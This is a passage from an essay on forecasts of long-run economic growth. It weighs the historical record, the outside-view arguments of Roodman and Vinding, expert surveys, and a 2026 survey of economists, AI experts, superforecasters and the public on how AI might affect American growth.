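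Suppose someone in 1960 had given a 50% chance to continued acceleration, 25% to a permanent end and 25% to an end followed by a restart. With noise of 2 points, the data since 1960 change these to about 9%, 45% and 45%. The chance of faster growth at some later date falls from 75% to about 55%, even though continued acceleration is now unlikely. The even split between a permanent end and a restart is arbitrary, and the data don't change it.

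The steady decades are some evidence against the idea that acceleration restarts at random. If each decade had a 10% chance of a restart, six decades would pass without one 53% of the time, so the record would roughly halve the odds of random restarts relative to a permanent end to acceleration. The record isn't evidence against a restart that requires machines able to do most human work, because nobody should have expected one before such machines existed. The probability of that kind of restart depends on evidence about AI and on the economics of automation.

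### Roodman's outside view and the tails of a forecast

Roodman recommends testing the usual forecast of world growth and his own curve against each other, without assuming that either should dominate. He borrows the distinction between inside and outside views from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that forecasts improve when people check the particulars of a case against what usually happened in similar cases. He treats the usual forecast of 2.5% a year or less as the inside view and his curve, which is based only on how the growth rate has changed over history, as the outside view.

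Even a small weight on the outside view greatly changes the extremes of a forecast, and therefore its average, but barely changes the median. Suppose there is a 95% chance that output grows by 2.5% a year until 2100, and a 5% chance that it grows at that rate until 2075 and by 30% a year after that. Output in 2100 is about 6 times its 2026 level in the first case and about 2,400 times in the second. The median forecast is still 6 times the 2026 level, but the average is about 124 times, nearly all of it from the unlikely case.

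The 5% is made up, and the average is almost proportional to it, so the average is only as trustworthy as that number. The average also depends on which similar cases the outside view uses. Vinding starts from growth in nature, where bodies and populations grow quickly and then level off, and an outside view based on those cases would predict a slowdown.

The unlikely case may still deserve more attention than its probability suggests if its consequences would be enormous. Vinding warns against letting this affect the forecast, because being important doesn't make an outcome more probable. Vinding also doubts that fast-growth futures deserve much more attention, since slow growth would give people more time to influence what happens.

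### What economists expect

Most economists accept some version of the standard story. Vinding cites a review of published long-run projections, which concluded that growth in output per person would most likely keep declining in most countries.

In the most recent and comprehensive survey of growth to 2100 that Davidson could find for his 2021 report, the experts' mean forecast was that world output per person would grow 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points. Over 74 years, 2.1% a year would make people 4.7 times richer. Growth one standard deviation lower or higher would make them 2.1 or 10 times richer, so even this conventional forecast covers a wide range of outcomes. Every expert thought it 90% likely that growth would average less than 5%.

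Davidson gives three reasons for caution. The experts did not specialise in forecasting this far ahead and rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average. The survey gave them growth rates for 1900 to 2000 but no information about the longer acceleration or AI. It also didn't ask about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely, which would have included explosive growth.

The second problem also limits how much the survey can add to the growth record. Experts who see a century of steady growth and forecast more of it are mostly extrapolating from the steady decades, so treating their forecasts as separate evidence would count those decades twice.

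### Surveys that ask about AI

A newer survey comes closer to asking about a restart. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) questioned people between October 2025 and February 2026, including 69 economists, 52 people who worked in AI companies or AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and although the experts received $100 an hour, only 147 of the 4,866 contacted finished it. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, but reweighting their answers to correct for this made little difference.

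Respondents forecast American economic growth, first based on their own expectations about AI and then under each of three scenarios for 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks while costing no more and being at least as reliable. It completes years of research in days, and robots can work in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%.

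The table shows the median forecasts for average growth in American output in 2045–49. The last column gives the median 10th and 90th percentiles.

| Group | Growth expected (% a year) | Growth if AI progress is rapid (% a year) | Range if rapid (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.0–7.0 |
| AI experts | 3.0 | 5.3 | 2.3–9.3 |
| Superforecasters | 2.5 | 4.0 | 1.0–7.0 |
| Public | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.5–7.1 |

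The economists' 2.5% is well above the 1.7% that official and private forecasters typically expect in the long run, so they do expect AI to add some growth. But even their forecast for the rapid scenario is below the 4.1% that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973. When Karger and colleagues pooled each group's answers, the economists put the probability of growth above 10% a year in the late 2040s at about 1%, rising to 5% if AI progress was rapid. The AI experts put it at about 10% if progress was rapid.

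These forecasts conflict with the models in which full automation makes growth explosive. The economists' written reasons explain some of the gap. They expected businesses to take decades to adopt AI, as happened with electricity and personal computers, and energy, chips and data centres to run short. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, adds that several economists doubted double-digit growth because no developed economy had sustained it.

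The last reason uses the steady decades to rule out something they can't test. The points about adoption and shortages are better grounds for doubt, because they concern how automation would work. They seem more convincing for 2030 than for the late 2040s, when businesses would have had almost twenty years to adjust.

Some forecasters expect acceleration to restart. The blogger Bayesian Investor, a member of the institute's regular panel, forecast American growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, which would multiply output more than 250-fold. The median forecast among the panel's economists and superforecasters was 2.5%, and the 90th percentile was 5%. The blogger's forecast is based partly on Hanson's growth modes, and so on the long record, while the economists rely on recent growth.

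Karger and colleagues found that disagreement about long-run growth came mainly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from views of how soon it would arrive. The 14% probability of the rapid scenario is probably out of date, because AI has advanced quickly since February 2026. Raising it would change the economists' overall forecast only slightly, since they expect 3.5% growth even in that scenario. Evidence that AI was speeding up growth across the economy would matter more to them than further evidence of what AI can do.
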